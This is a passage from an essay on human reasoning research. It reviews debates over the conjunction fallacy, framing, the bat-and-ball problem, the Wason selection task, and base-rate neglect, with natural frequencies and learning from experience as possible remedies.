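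Tversky and Kahneman also tested doctors, using lists of symptoms. Each list included an unlikely symptom and, as a separate item, the same symptom together with a typical one. On average, 91 per cent of the doctors ranked the pair as more likely than the unlikely symptom listed by itself. The instructions said that a patient could have more than one of the conditions. Afterwards the experimenters asked 62 of the doctors whether they had taken each symptom to be the patient's only one or one among others. Sixty said one among others, so the "only symptom" reading explains almost none of the rankings.

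In 2004 Katya Tentori, Nicolao Bonini and Daniel Osherson ran another check, asking about a person drawn at random from Scandinavia, where blond hair and blue eyes are common. The problem included no personality sketch, so participants did not have to work out how to use one. It offered three options: blond hair, blond hair and blue eyes, and blond hair without blue eyes. Because the third option was listed, participants had little reason to think that the first excluded blue eyes. The researchers also tested how participants understood "and". Most took it in its logical sense, and many of these still judged the conjunction more probable than blond hair, whether the question was about probability or about numbers of people.

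The rival reading also cannot arise when each person sees only one of the statements. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* makes this point about an experiment at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982. Half the forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other half estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a suspension. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 per cent for the suspension and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension. No forecaster contradicted himself, but if their beliefs had been consistent and had not depended on which question they saw, the second figure should not have been higher, apart from chance differences between the groups. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that comparisons between groups can mislead, because each question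 brings its own context to mind. That may be true, but here the added context made a narrower event seem more likely, which is the error Tversky and Kahneman were describing.

### "Probable" heard as "plausible"

Dictionaries give "probable" several senses, including plausible, credible and supported by evidence, and a story can become more plausible as it gains detail. Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students in Munich to do the Linda problem and then explain the problem to an imaginary person who did not know the German word for "probability". Fifteen students broke the conjunction rule, and only 7 of the group's 39 paraphrases of the word had a mathematical sense.

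The paraphrases are good evidence that few participants were thinking of probability theory, but weaker evidence that their answers were correct given how they understood the question. The most common paraphrase was "possibility". Linda can be a feminist bank teller only if she can be a bank teller, so someone judging possibility should not have ranked the longer description higher. The majority answer is easier to defend if people were judging how well each description fitted Linda. However, Tversky and Kahneman also think that people judge by fit. On this point, the two sides mostly disagree about whether participants took the question to be about fit, or understood that it was about probability but answered an easier question instead.

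Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked some students in Salzburg how typical Linda was of each category before asking about probability. These students had no reason to think that the second question repeated the first. Errors fell from 88 to 59 per cent, and from 82 to 27 per cent among students who thought aloud. But of the 16 students who thought aloud and got the order right, only 5 mentioned that feminist bank tellers are a subset of bank tellers. Another 7 thought that no woman could be both.

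Errors fall most when people are asked "how many" instead of "how probable". In 1988 Klaus Fiedler gave people seven such problems. The error rate was 73 per cent when he asked about probability and 23 per cent when he asked for numbers out of a group. Hertwig and Gigerenzer described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers, and how many were bank tellers and active feminists. In one study, none of the 20 participants broke the conjunction rule, and 54 of the 55 paraphrases they gave of "frequency" were numerical. In another, 3 of 23 participants broke the rule.

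The explanation is less certain. Tversky and Kahneman had already found this effect in a question about heart attacks, where 65 per cent of people erred when asked for percentages and 25 per cent when asked for numbers of men. They thought counting made it easier to see that one class included the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested this by removing the cues to classes. When they described a single Linda and did not say how many women there were, but still asked for numbers, only 16 per cent erred. When they described 200 women and asked for a probability, 67 per cent did. These results favour their view that the word "probability" matters. But asking "how many of these women" also prompts people to count, so the wording may have changed both what people understood and how easily they saw the answer. Part of the effect also comes from asking for estimates instead of rankings, which by itself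 reduces errors by about 30 percentage points.

Asking people to bet avoids the word "probable". Tversky and Kahneman asked 60 students which statement about Linda they would bet on to win $10, and 56 per cent chose the longer one. In another test, they told students they would roll a die with four green faces and two red ones 20 times. Students could win $25 if the sequence they chose appeared. The options included RGRRR and GRGRRR, where R is red and G is green. The second contains the first, so anyone who wins with the second would also have won with the first. Yet 65 per cent of the 125 students who played for real money chose the second, which has a higher proportion of green and so looks more like the die.

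Macdonald, in a paper that Hertwig and Gigerenzer cite, suggested that people might have ignored the order and bet on the numbers of reds and greens. If so, the second option is the better bet, since the probability of two greens in six rolls is 0.082 and that of one green in five is 0.041. But the instructions asked for a sequence that appears on successive rolls. When Tversky and Kahneman showed other students an argument for each sequence, 76 per cent picked the correct argument. Most people could therefore recognise the rule here, although most had not used it unprompted.

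### An experiment by both sides

By the late 1990s, researchers were also disputing how participants understood the word "and". "We invited friends and colleagues" means that both kinds of people were invited, not that every guest was both. If participants read "bank tellers and active feminists" in this way, they were adding two groups together and were right to give a larger number than for bank tellers alone. Hertwig found signs of this in 1997, when 30 per cent of the participants who saw the phrase asked which meaning he intended.

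Hertwig and Kahneman agreed to test the matter together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) gave each group of participants one description and asked how many of 100 people like Linda fitted it. Hertwig proposed the phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which is hard to read as meaning bank tellers plus feminists, and predicted that the conjunction effect would vanish. Kahneman predicted that it would remain.

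The first experiment, in which participants also estimated the number of high school teachers, supported Kahneman. Hertwig then proposed dropping that extra item, and without it his phrase removed the effect. Kahneman suspected that people judge by resemblance when they have something to compare. In the third experiment, participants therefore ranked the target among five other descriptions before estimating, and the effect returned. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the study with 1,032 people and no extra items. The figures below are average estimates out of 100.

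| Description | One extra item | No extra item | Five extra items | Chandrashekar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |

In the replication, Hertwig's phrase made no difference even without extra items, which contradicts the one result in his favour. The replication also shows that the conjunction effect isn't universal. It didn't appear in a parallel story about James, a rebellious dropout from a family of artists, where people gave slightly lower estimates for Republicans who were artists than for Republicans.

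Misreading accounts for a large part of the original result. When the same person judges both descriptions of Linda, about half still err in several of the versions that spell out "whether or not", and a quarter or fewer err in most studies that use numbers of women. The original error rate of 85 to 89 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how many people reject the conjunction rule. People still tend to give higher estimates to a description that fits better, but they often correct this once they see both descriptions as groups they can count. This matters for step 5 of the argument, because someone who applies a rule when the problem makes it obvious has at least some grasp of it.

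### Framing and what a speaker's choice of words gives away

In the disease problem, from a 1981 article by Tversky and Kahneman, participants chose between two programmes for fighting an epidemic that threatened 600 lives. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the group that read this version, 72 per cent chose the certain programme. A second group read that 400 people would die under the certain programme, with the gamble also described in deaths, and only 22 per cent chose the certain programme. The normative standard here is that equivalent descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice.

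The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that logically equivalent descriptions can carry different information, because a speaker's choice between them gives the listener a clue to what the speaker thinks. They call this *information leakage*. In one of their experiments, participants poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one. When the experimenter then asked for the "half-empty" cup, participants tended to pick the one that had been full. In a study with Jonathan Nelson, McKenzie found that speakers tend to describe things by whichever proportion is higher than usual. A doctor is therefore more likely to quote a treatment's mortality rate if it kills more patients than other treatments do. Sher and McKenzie also found that people describe things they like in more positive terms.

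A patient who prefers a treatment with "80 per cent survival" to one with "20 per cent mortality" may be reacting to a real clue in the wording. In 2017 Lim Leong, working with McKenzie, Sher and Johannes Müller-Trede, tested whether such clues could produce a framing effect. Participants read about a basketball player's record in terms of either shots made or shots missed. Those who read about shots made gave lower estimates of how often the average player scored, which made this player look better by comparison. The experimenters then gave each estimate to a new participant as background information, along with a neutral description of the player. The new participants rated the player more highly if their estimate came from someone who had read about shots made. The inferences alone were therefore enough to reproduce the usual effect.

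This is strong evidence that some framing effects arise because people draw sensible inferences from the wording. In the laboratory these inferences are wrong, because the experimenter assigns the wording at random, but a listener who has dealt only with ordinary speakers can't be expected to know that.

The account works less well for the disease problem. "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" at least 400, in which case the certain programme is better in the first version. In 2014 David Mandel reported that the framing effect vanished when he added "exactly" to the numbers, and that most people took the standard wording to mean "at least". But two years later Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin used instructions, examples and quizzes to make sure participants knew that saving 200 meant that 400 would die. Those who understood this still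 showed strong framing effects.

In a 2006 study, Benedetto De Martino and colleagues had already removed nearly all the information that a frame could carry. Twenty people began each round with a sum such as £50 and chose between a sure amount and a gamble for the whole sum. On some rounds the sure option was to keep £20, and on others to lose £30. They knew the starting sum and saw both kinds of round many times, so the wording told them nothing about anybody's opinion. They gambled on 43 per cent of the rounds with "keep" and 62 per cent of those with "lose". This is a smaller shift than in the disease problem, as one would expect if leakage and ambiguity explain part of the original effect and the wording itself explains the rest.

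### The bat and the ball

The philosopher Emma Borg uses the same approach to defend the view that individuals generally act on their reasons. *In Defence of Individual Rationality* (Borg, 2022) attributes the Linda and framing results largely to what participants think the speaker means, and extends this explanation to the bat-and-ball problem. Borg thinks five cents is correct only if people hear "the bat costs $1 more than the ball" as a comparison of the two prices, which she calls an unusual sort of question. She suggests most people take it to mean what they would have to pay for the bat after buying the ball. On that reading, the bat costs a dollar and the ball costs ten cents.

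This reading is possible, since a shopper might say "another dollar gets you the bat". If it explains the errors, people should make the same kind of mistake whenever a problem has the same form. In 2005 Frederick had already asked about a banana and a bagel that cost 37 cents together, with the banana costing 13 cents more than the bagel. The bagel costs 24 cents on Borg's reading and 12 cents on the intended one. Frederick reported that people got this problem wrong far less often than the bat-and-ball problem, although the wording is the same apart from the objects and prices. The difference is easier to explain by the numbers, because $1.10 splits at once into a dollar and ten cents, while 37 cents has no obvious split and people have to work it out.

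In 2013, Wim De Neys, Sandrine Rossi and Olivier Houdé gave students a problem of the usual form and another in which a magazine and a banana cost $2.90 together and the magazine costs $2. The second problem states outright what Borg thinks people hear in the first. Students who gave the tempting wrong answer to the first problem were less confident in it than in their answer to the second. If they had heard both problems in the same way, they should have been equally confident. But ambiguous wording in the first problem might also have lowered their confidence, so this result counts against Borg less clearly than Frederick's does.

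In 2023 Andrew Meyer and Frederick reported 59 further studies with more than 72,000 participants, most of them on this problem. Many people kept their answer even when the experimenters showed them simple arithmetic that contradicted it. Borg might predict this, because someone who understood the sentence in her way would probably think arithmetic about the difference in price was irrelevant. But people kept a wrong answer more often when it was close to the right one. Her account gives no reason to expect this, because the meaning of "costs more than" doesn't depend on how close an answer is. Some people may understand the sentence as she describes, but the evidence suggests that haste and a tempting wrong answer explain most of the errors.

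### Checking a rival reading

Anyone who looks hard enough can find a reading of a question that makes a participant's answer sensible. Hertwig and Ortmann, in *The Cognitive Illusion Controversy*, describe this as a general problem, because every experiment tests a theory together with extra assumptions, such as how people understand the instructions. A defender of the theory can therefore always blame an unwelcome result on one of those assumptions. They agree with the economist Vernon Smith that such disputes lead to better experiments, but after a decade of the dispute over cognitive illusions, they doubt that more experiments always make things clearer.

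A claim about interpretation is worth testing when it predicts something besides the answer it was meant to explain, such as how people will paraphrase the question, or that errors will disappear when the wording rules the reading out. The doctors' replies about symptoms were a test of this kind, and so was Hertwig's phrase "and are". Similarly, if researchers who report biases explain every improvement by saying that the new wording contained a helpful cue, they need to say in advance what counts as a cue. Kahneman did roughly this when he predicted that extra items would bring the conjunction effect back.

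Appealing to how participants read the question becomes a problem when a defender adopts a new reading each time an experiment rules out the last one. Borg accepts that even if people take Linda to be a feminist, judging a conjunction more probable than one of its parts is still a mistake. She then suggests that people may think of probability as frequency, may take "bank teller" to exclude feminists, or may take "more probable" loosely and give the most informative description they can support. Each may be true of some participants. But if a defender can use whichever one fits the answer, no answer could count against the defence, which is also the weakness of Cohen's account of competence.

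Tversky and Kahneman proposed calling an answer a fallacy only if most of the people who gave it would agree, after a suitable explanation, that they had made a real error, not just a verbal one, and that they should have known better. People who only misunderstood the question tend to say they knew the right answer all along. When the experimenters showed 24 doctors their mistakes about the symptoms, the doctors did not defend their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. The students who had done the Linda problem were harder to classify. Most did not try to defend their answers either, but one, after admitting that the conjunction rule was valid, said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

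## Familiar content and the way information is given

Ambiguous wording explains part of the error rate in the Linda and framing problems. People's performance can also change when researchers keep a problem's logical form but change its subject matter, or keep its facts but state the numbers differently. On some problems, such changes raise the share of correct answers from about one in ten to three in four. This matters for step 5 of the argument because people who solve one version have some ability that the other version does not bring out. It also matters for step 6 because the versions may differ in how closely they resemble everyday problems.

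### Beer drinkers and envelopes

Wason's rule about vowels and even numbers has the form "if P, then Q", which only a P without a Q can break. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students in Florida to imagine they were police officers enforcing a rule of the same form, that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Each card showed either a person's drink or their age.

| Card | Wason's rule | Drinking rule | Could it reveal a violation? |
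|---|---|---|---|
| P | E | Beer | Yes, if the other side is not-Q |
| not-P | K | Coke | No |
| Q | 4 | 22 years old | No |
| not-Q | 7 | 16 years old | Yes, if the other side is P |

About three quarters of the students chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Hardly any of them solved a version with letters and numbers.

The difference holds across many studies. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 228 experiments and compared the four most common choices: P alone; P and Q; P, Q and not-Q; and the correct pair, P and not-Q. The correct pair made up 19 per cent of these choices when the rule was abstract, 29 per cent when it described something from everyday life, and 64 per cent when it was *deontic*, meaning that it set out what people may or must do. The 19 per cent figure is higher than the usual one in ten partly because Ragni and colleagues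 left out the rarer combinations, all of which are wrong.

Psychologists first thought that concrete, familiar material made the task easier. In 1972 Philip Johnson-Laird and colleagues asked British participants to sort post under the rule that a sealed letter must carry a fivepenny stamp. Eighty-one per cent chose correctly, compared with 15 per cent of the same people on the abstract version. But when Griggs and Cox tried the postal rule on Americans, it did not help. Evelyn Golding found that it helped older British people, who remembered a similar regulation, but not younger ones. Perhaps people succeeded by remembering cases in which someone had broken the rule.

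Memory can't be the whole explanation either. Ken Manktelow and Jonathan Evans used rules about familiar food and drink, such as "If I eat haddock, then I drink gin", and their participants did no better than usual. Roy D'Andrade's participants did well with a rule that a department manager must initial any large sales receipt, although few could have had experience of such a rule.

### Permissions and cheats

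Cheng and Holyoak (1985), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas*, proposed that people learn general sets of rules for common types of situation, such as causes, obligations and permissions. The set for permissions has four rules:

1. Someone who takes the action must meet the condition.
2. Someone who does not take the action need not meet the condition.
3. Someone who meets the condition may take the action.
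4. Someone who does not meet the condition must not take the action.

The fourth rule leads directly to the 16-year-old, who corresponds to the card that most people overlook in the abstract task.

Cheng and Holyoak tested this with students in Hong Kong, where a postal rule like the British one had applied until about six months earlier, and in Michigan, where there had been no such rule. One problem was about sealed envelopes, and the other was about an immigration officer in Manila who had to check that every arriving passenger's form listed cholera. Some students were also told the purpose of each rule. The post office charged more for personal letters, which people usually seal, and the form listed the passenger's inoculations. Without a stated purpose, only the Hong Kong students did well, and only on the envelope problem. With it, both groups did well on both problems. Learning the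 purpose gave the Michigan students no experience of either rule, so memory of violations does not easily explain their success.

Cheng and Holyoak then removed almost all the content. Students imagined an authority enforcing regulations under which anyone who takes "action A" must first satisfy "precondition P". When this problem came first, 61 per cent chose correctly, compared with 19 per cent of those who began with a rule about letters and numbers. Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, objected that the comparison was unfair because only the permission problem explained its rule a second time in other words. Everyone also has plenty of experience with preconditions, so memory could still explain the result.

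Leda Cosmides argued that natural selection gave humans a specialised ability to reason about exchange. People who trade favours need to detect *cheats*, who take a benefit without giving what is required in return. So that participants could not answer from memory, she invented rules from fictitious cultures, such as "If a man eats cassava root, he must have a tattoo on his face." In one story, cassava root was a rationed benefit and the tattoo was a requirement for it. In the other, the rule only described which men ate what, perhaps because men with tattoos lived where cassava grew. Of 24 Harvard students, 75 per cent chose P and not-Q after the exchange story and 21 per cent after the descriptive one. In a second experiment, where the exchange rule was a private bargain instead of a law, the figures were 71 and 25 per cent. A familiar descriptive rule about transport produced only 46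 per cent in the first experiment and 38 per cent in the second.

Cosmides also reversed the rule to "If a man has a tattoo on his face, he eats cassava root." The cheat is still the man who eats cassava without a tattoo, but eating cassava is now Q and having no tattoo is not-P. Read strictly, the reversed rule places no limit on what men without tattoos may eat, and the logically correct choice is still P and not-Q. In two experiments with 24 students each, 67 and 75 per cent chose not-P and Q, and only one of the 48 students chose P and not-Q, so the exchange story had not simply made people more logical.

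But the reversal does not show that the ability is specific to detecting cheats. Cheng and Holyoak (1989) replied that some rules help people reason even though they involve no exchange, such as the inoculation rule, where an immigration officer protecting public health is not trading with the passengers. In 1992 Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug used the rule that an employee who works at the weekend gets a day off during the week. Participants playing the employee tended to look for people who had worked at the weekend without getting a day off, while those playing the employer tended to look for people who had taken a day off without working at the weekend. Gigerenzer and Hug took this as evidence that people search for cheats, but Holyoak and Cheng (1995), in *Pragmatic Reasoning With a Point of View*, derive the same reversal from their permission and obligation rules together with the reasoner's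 point of view.

Better evidence for a separate ability comes from a patient whom Valerie Stone and colleagues described in 2002. After brain damage, he did much worse with rules about exchange than with rules about safety precautions, whereas other people do about equally well with both. This is hard to explain if people reason about both kinds of rule in the same way, but the evidence comes from one patient. Cosmides accepts that her experiments did not directly test whether the ability is innate or learned.

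### Making a descriptive rule easy

Participants also have a different task with permission and exchange rules than with Wason's rule. The police officer takes the drinking rule as given and looks for people who break it, while Wason's participants have to find out whether a rule is true. In *Relevance theory explains the selection task*, Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995) tried to make the second kind of problem easy without using permissions or cheating.

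On their account, people spontaneously draw consequences from a statement, beginning with the easiest, and stop when the statement seems relevant enough. They then pick the cards that test those consequences. The easiest consequence of Wason's rule is that the card showing E has an even number on the back, and people who stop there choose E alone. Others infer that some cards have both a vowel and an even number, and they choose E and 4. People choose the correct pair when they understand the rule as a denial that there are any Ps without Q. An experimenter can encourage this by making cases of P without Q easy to think of and giving people a reason to care whether they exist.

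Sperber and colleagues followed this recipe in four experiments, with 17 to 27 people answering each version.

- The leader of a sect, suspected of having had virgins artificially inseminated, insists that if a woman in his sect has a child, she has had sex. The correct pair was the choice of 78 per cent, against 26 per cent of the same people on an abstract version.
- A clerk who doubts that bachelors want to look after children bets that if a volunteer is male, he is married. Here 65 per cent chose correctly. When she instead bet that male volunteers would be dark-haired, 16 per cent did.
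- A prince who denies that his country has economic problems says that everyone of working age has a job. Here 70 per cent chose correctly, against 25 per cent when he said that everyone over 65 was without one. The rest of the story was almost word for word the same.
- In an abstract problem about a machine that prints cards, the rule was that a card with a 6 on the front has an E on the back. When the machine had been making faulty cards and the story specified what a faulty card looked like, 57 per cent chose correctly. With only one of these two aids, 38 per cent did, and with neither, 5 per cent.

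None of these rules permits anything or requires anything in return, so people can find the right cards without a permission or a possible cheat. The experiments are too small to measure the effect precisely, but the last two leave few other explanations because they hardly changed the stories or the rules. Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001) later had the same people test a rule both as a description and as a regulation (*Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?*). They found that in both cases context could lead people towards either the right pair of cards or the wrong one.

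Another version of the task shows that a correct choice need not involve much reasoning. Evans found in 1972 that about 60 per cent of people choose correctly when the rule has the form "if there is an A on one side, there is not a 7 on the other". The correct cards are then A and 7, the two the rule mentions. Evans thinks people simply attend to the cards named in a rule, which leads them to the wrong pair in the standard version and the right one here. Sperber and colleagues think people understand the negative rule as a denial, which also fits the result.

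### Choosing the most informative cards

The explanations so far assume that P and not-Q is the right choice. Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, reject this assumption. They suppose that people treat the rule as a hypothesis about the world in general and look for the cards that would give them the most information about it. The hypothesis is that every P is a Q, and the alternative is that P and Q are unrelated.

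Suppose one thing in ten is a P, one in five is a Q, and someone thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely.

- Turning over the P card will reveal a Q for certain if the rule holds, but only one time in five if it does not. Finding a Q raises the probability of the rule from 1/2 to 5/6, and finding no Q refutes it.
- Turning over the Q card may reveal a P. Under the rule half of all Qs are Ps, and otherwise one in ten is, so finding a P also raises the probability to 5/6.
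- Turning over the not-Q card would refute the rule if it revealed a P. But even if the rule is false, this happens only one time in ten, and otherwise the person learns almost nothing.

One bit is the uncertainty of being evenly divided between two possibilities. On average, turning over the P card reduces uncertainty by 0.61 bits, the Q card by 0.15, the not-Q card by 0.05 and the not-P card by 0.01. In the abstract task, people also tend to choose P most often, followed by Q, not-Q and not-P.

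The order depends on P and Q being rare. If most things were Ps and Qs, the not-Q card would be more informative than the Q card. McKenzie and Laurie Mikkelsen reported in 2000 that people assume rarity when they hear a rule of this form. This is sensible, since people seldom state rules about features that nearly everything has.

Sperber and colleagues' experiment with the volunteers counts against the proposal. The clerk had said that men would be unwilling to volunteer, so participants should have expected few men, which makes the not-Q card less informative on Oaksford and Chater's measure. Yet 76 per cent chose it, against 31 per cent in the version about hair, where nobody had suggested that men would be rare. Oaksford and Chater (1995), in *Information gain explains relevance which explains the selection task*, replied that the two accounts were compatible. Other critics questioned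 the standard. Evans and David Over thought the measure of information was wrong, and Donald Laming argued that a correct Bayesian analysis agrees with logic. Oaksford and Chater answered them in *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996) and modified their model to fit more of the data.

The main difficulty is that Wason asked about the four cards on the table, not about cards in general, and turning over P and not-Q is enough to answer that question. If Oaksford and Chater are right, someone who chooses E and 4 is using a good method for a different and more common question. People's habits could then be defended as ecologically rational, but the answer would still be wrong for the question Wason asked.

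Even on Wason's question, some answers that researchers score as simply incorrect are less serious mistakes than that scoring implies. Suppose that the P card and the not-Q card each have an independent 50% chance of breaking the rule. Someone who turns over only the P card, and calls the rule true unless that card breaks it, will be wrong only when the P card fits the rule and the not-Q card breaks it, which happens one time in four.

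Ragni and colleagues count fifteen theories of the selection task, which they call an embarrassing number. They argue against any theory in which people choose each card independently. In one experiment with 351 participants, the combinations people chose were more predictable than in any of 10,000 simulations that kept each card's overall popularity but had people choose the cards separately. Ragni and colleagues prefer an explanation that Johnson-Laird and Wason gave in 1970. In the later version that Khemlani (2018) describes in *50 years of the selection task*, intuition leads people to cards that match the rule, and deliberation leads some of them to possible counterexamples. David Kellen and Karl Christoph Klauer objected that a good theory should predict all sixteen possible combinations of cards, including the rare ones.

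### Reasoning or knowing the rule

Anyone who knows the law on drinking can pick out the 16-year-old without thinking about conditionals, so success on that problem may show only that people know the rule. But Cosmides's students had never seen the cassava rule, and Cheng and Holyoak's were given only "action A" and "precondition P". These students had to work out from a description who would be breaking the rule, and applying a general idea to a new case in this way is reasoning in the ordinary sense.

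It is less clear that the students were reasoning logically. Rules of the same logical form call for the same cards, but their choices changed with the subject matter. A defender of their reasoning can reply that in a society that rations cassava, "if a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root" naturally means that only men with tattoos may eat it. If the students understood the reversed rule this way, they chose the right cards. The reply works less well for the abstract task. Someone who takes Wason's rule to hold in both directions should turn over all four cards, since each could break it, but few people do. Cheng and Holyoak argue that no logical reading of the rule justifies choosing just P and Q.

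If people solved the easier versions by a general grasp of conditionals, practice on those versions should help them with the abstract version, which uses letters and numbers. The evidence for this is modest. In Cheng and Holyoak's study, 39 per cent solved the abstract problem when it came after the permission problem and 19 per cent when it came before, but the order made no statistically significant difference overall. The students in Sperber and colleagues' study did better on the abstract version when they had first done the problem about the sect.

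Most people can work out who is breaking a rule when they understand its purpose, and many can test a factual claim when they have a reason to doubt it. Far fewer look for counterexamples to an arbitrary statement without such help. Large payments do little to change this. Groups that discuss the task often find the answer, however, which suggests that many people can recognise a good argument for the right cards when they hear one.

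### Base rates and natural frequencies

In 1978 Ward Casscells and colleagues asked staff and students at Harvard Medical School how likely it is that a person who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a false positive rate of 5 per cent. Samuels and Stich report that 45 per cent of them gave 95 per cent as the answer, which ignores the base rate, and that only 18 per cent came close to the correct answer of about 2 per cent.

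A similar problem, about breast cancer screening, has become the standard example. Of the women screened, 1 per cent have breast cancer. A woman with cancer has an 80 per cent chance of a positive mammogram, and a woman without it has a 9.6 per cent chance. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer? By Bayes' rule:

P(cancer | positive) = P(cancer) × P(positive | cancer) ÷ P(positive)

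A positive result can come from a woman with cancer or from one without it, so

P(positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) + (0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 + 0.095 = 0.103

and the answer is 0.008 ÷ 0.103, or about 7.8 per cent. David Eddy reported in 1982 that about 95 in 100 doctors who answered a nearly identical problem gave figures around 75 per cent.

Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage proposed in 1995 that the difficulty lies mostly in how the problem states the numbers. They restated them as *natural frequencies*, the counts that a person would get by observing cases one after another:

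- Of every 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer.
- Of these 10, 8 test positive.
- Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 test positive.

Of the 103 women who test positive, 8 have cancer, which is again 7.8 per cent. The calculation is shorter because the counts already include the base rate. Only 10 women had cancer to begin with, so there is no need to multiply the 8 by 1 per cent. This advantage disappears if the problem says that 80 of every 100 women with cancer and 96 of every 1,000 without it test positive, because these frequencies do not include the base rate.

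Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students in Salzburg fifteen problems of this kind. The students reasoned as Bayes' rule requires in 16 per cent of cases when the problems used probabilities and in 46 per cent when they used natural frequencies. In a later study of 48 doctors, the figures were 10 and 46 per cent. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage explained the difference by evolution, arguing that humans and other animals learned about risks from cases they met, while people have used percentages for only a few centuries.

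Leda Cosmides and John Tooby reported a larger improvement in 1996. When they restated the Harvard problem in frequencies, Samuels and Stich report, 76 per cent answered correctly. The comparison with the original 18 per cent overstates the effect of the new format, because Cosmides and Tooby also changed the information in the problem. The Harvard question left out how often the test detects the disease when it is present, which Bayes' rule requires. In the new version, they told participants that it always does and explained what a false positive was.

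In a 2017 meta-analysis, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs pooled 226 performance estimates from 35 articles. On average, 4 per cent of people solved such problems when they gave the information as probabilities, and 24 per cent when they gave it as natural frequencies. Natural frequencies therefore raised the success rate about sixfold, but about three quarters of people still failed. Diagrams helped with both formats, as did versions that gave the needed totals directly.

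In 2018, Patrick Weber, Karin Binder and Stefan Krauss studied what those people were doing wrong. Many of the university students they tested had turned the frequencies back into probabilities and then got lost in the calculation. Weber and colleagues suggest that schools may have taught them to expect probabilities. If so, part of the failure comes from a method the students had learned and trusted, but they still did not notice that the frequencies they were given made the problem simpler.

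Researchers also disagree about why natural frequencies help. Steven Sloman and colleagues argued in 2003 that counts make it easy to see one group as part of another, as the 8 women are part of the 103. In their experiments, people did about as well with probabilities as with counts once the wording made these relations clear. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage reply that some of the successful "probability" versions are natural frequencies worded as chances out of 1,000. Both sides agree that the usual wording of the problem hides a structure that many people can use when they see it, but they disagree about whether evolution adapted the mind to counts in particular.

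The improvement shows that many people who ignore a base rate stated as a percentage can use it when it is part of the counts. It does not show that everyone has a sound method that percentages keep them from using. In 2022 Elina Stengård and colleagues tested people on problems with a much wider range of base rates and test accuracies than usual. They found two groups, one that almost entirely ignored the base rate and one that took almost full account of it. An average over both groups describes neither well, and the claim that people neglect base rates is true only of some individuals.

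### Learning from experience

Natural frequencies still summarize cases on paper, whereas participants in 1960s experiments usually saw the cases themselves. In one task, the experimenter filled one bag with 70 per cent red and 30 per cent blue poker chips and another with the reverse, then drew chips from one of them. After each chip, participants estimated the probability that the chips were coming from the mostly red bag, and they repeated this for many samples. Morais and Hertwig, in *Experimental Methods Are Not Neutral Tools*, contrast this with the engineers and lawyers problem, in which people read everything at once, answered, and never learned whether they were right.

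Hertwig and Lejarraga (2021) examined how common each method was in 604 experiments on Bayesian reasoning, the probability of compound events, framing and anchoring. Before the 1970s, participants usually learned from experience, with practice and feedback. After Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article, researchers mostly used written descriptions, which are cheaper and quicker to run. Morais and Hertwig conclude that this change was a key reason why psychologists stopped seeing people as intuitive statisticians and came to see them as irrational. They add that between 1972 and 1981, other authors were almost six times as likely to cite an article reporting poor performance as one reporting good performance.

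The analysis shows that the method and the conclusion changed together, but the two groups of researchers also chose different problems. To isolate the effect of the method, an experiment would have to give people the same problem using both methods.

In 1988, Gigerenzer, Wolfgang Hell and Hartmut Blank ran an experiment with the engineers and lawyers problem. Participants in the original study were told that the descriptions were drawn at random, but Kahneman and Tversky had written them for the experiment. The base rate matters only if the draw is random, so Gigerenzer and colleagues let some participants draw from an urn themselves and see that it was. These participants' estimates came closer to Bayes' rule than to what representativeness predicts. Those who only read that the draw was random neglected the base rate, as in the original study. In a second experiment, participants estimated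 a football team's chance of winning from its record over the season and the score at half-time. The problem had the same structure, and their judgments were indistinguishable from the predictions of Bayes' rule.

The urn result counts against the idea that people always judge by resemblance, since the descriptions were equally vivid in both conditions. It also suggests a sensible reason for neglecting the base rate. Outside the laboratory, someone who describes a person's character and hobbies has usually chosen that person for a reason, so the share of engineers in some larger pool is of little use. The participants had read that the draw was random, but apparently did not take this seriously until they saw the draw happen.

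Experience also helps with other problems. In 2011 Robin Hogarth and Emre Soyer gave people seven well-known probability puzzles, then let them run a computer simulation that showed the outcomes one at a time. After watching the simulation, even participants who knew no statistics mostly reached accurate answers. They did so by counting how often something happened, which is a different ability from working out the answer from a description and is available only when someone can repeat the situation many times.

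Experience also produces errors. Suppose that one bag of poker chips is 70 per cent red and another is 30 per cent red. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, replacing each one, and 8 are red. The odds that they came from the mostly red bag are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97 per cent. Participants typically said between 70 and 80 per cent. Edwards described this as conservatism, the tendency to revise beliefs too little, and it is the opposite of the error in the engineer problem.

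Choices between gambles show a similar contrast. In 2004 Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev offered people a choice between a sure gain of 3 and an 80 per cent chance of 4. Half the participants read these figures. The others learned about the options by pressing buttons as many times as they liked before choosing. Each press showed one outcome. The table includes a second choice, in which the gamble was a 10 per cent chance of 32.

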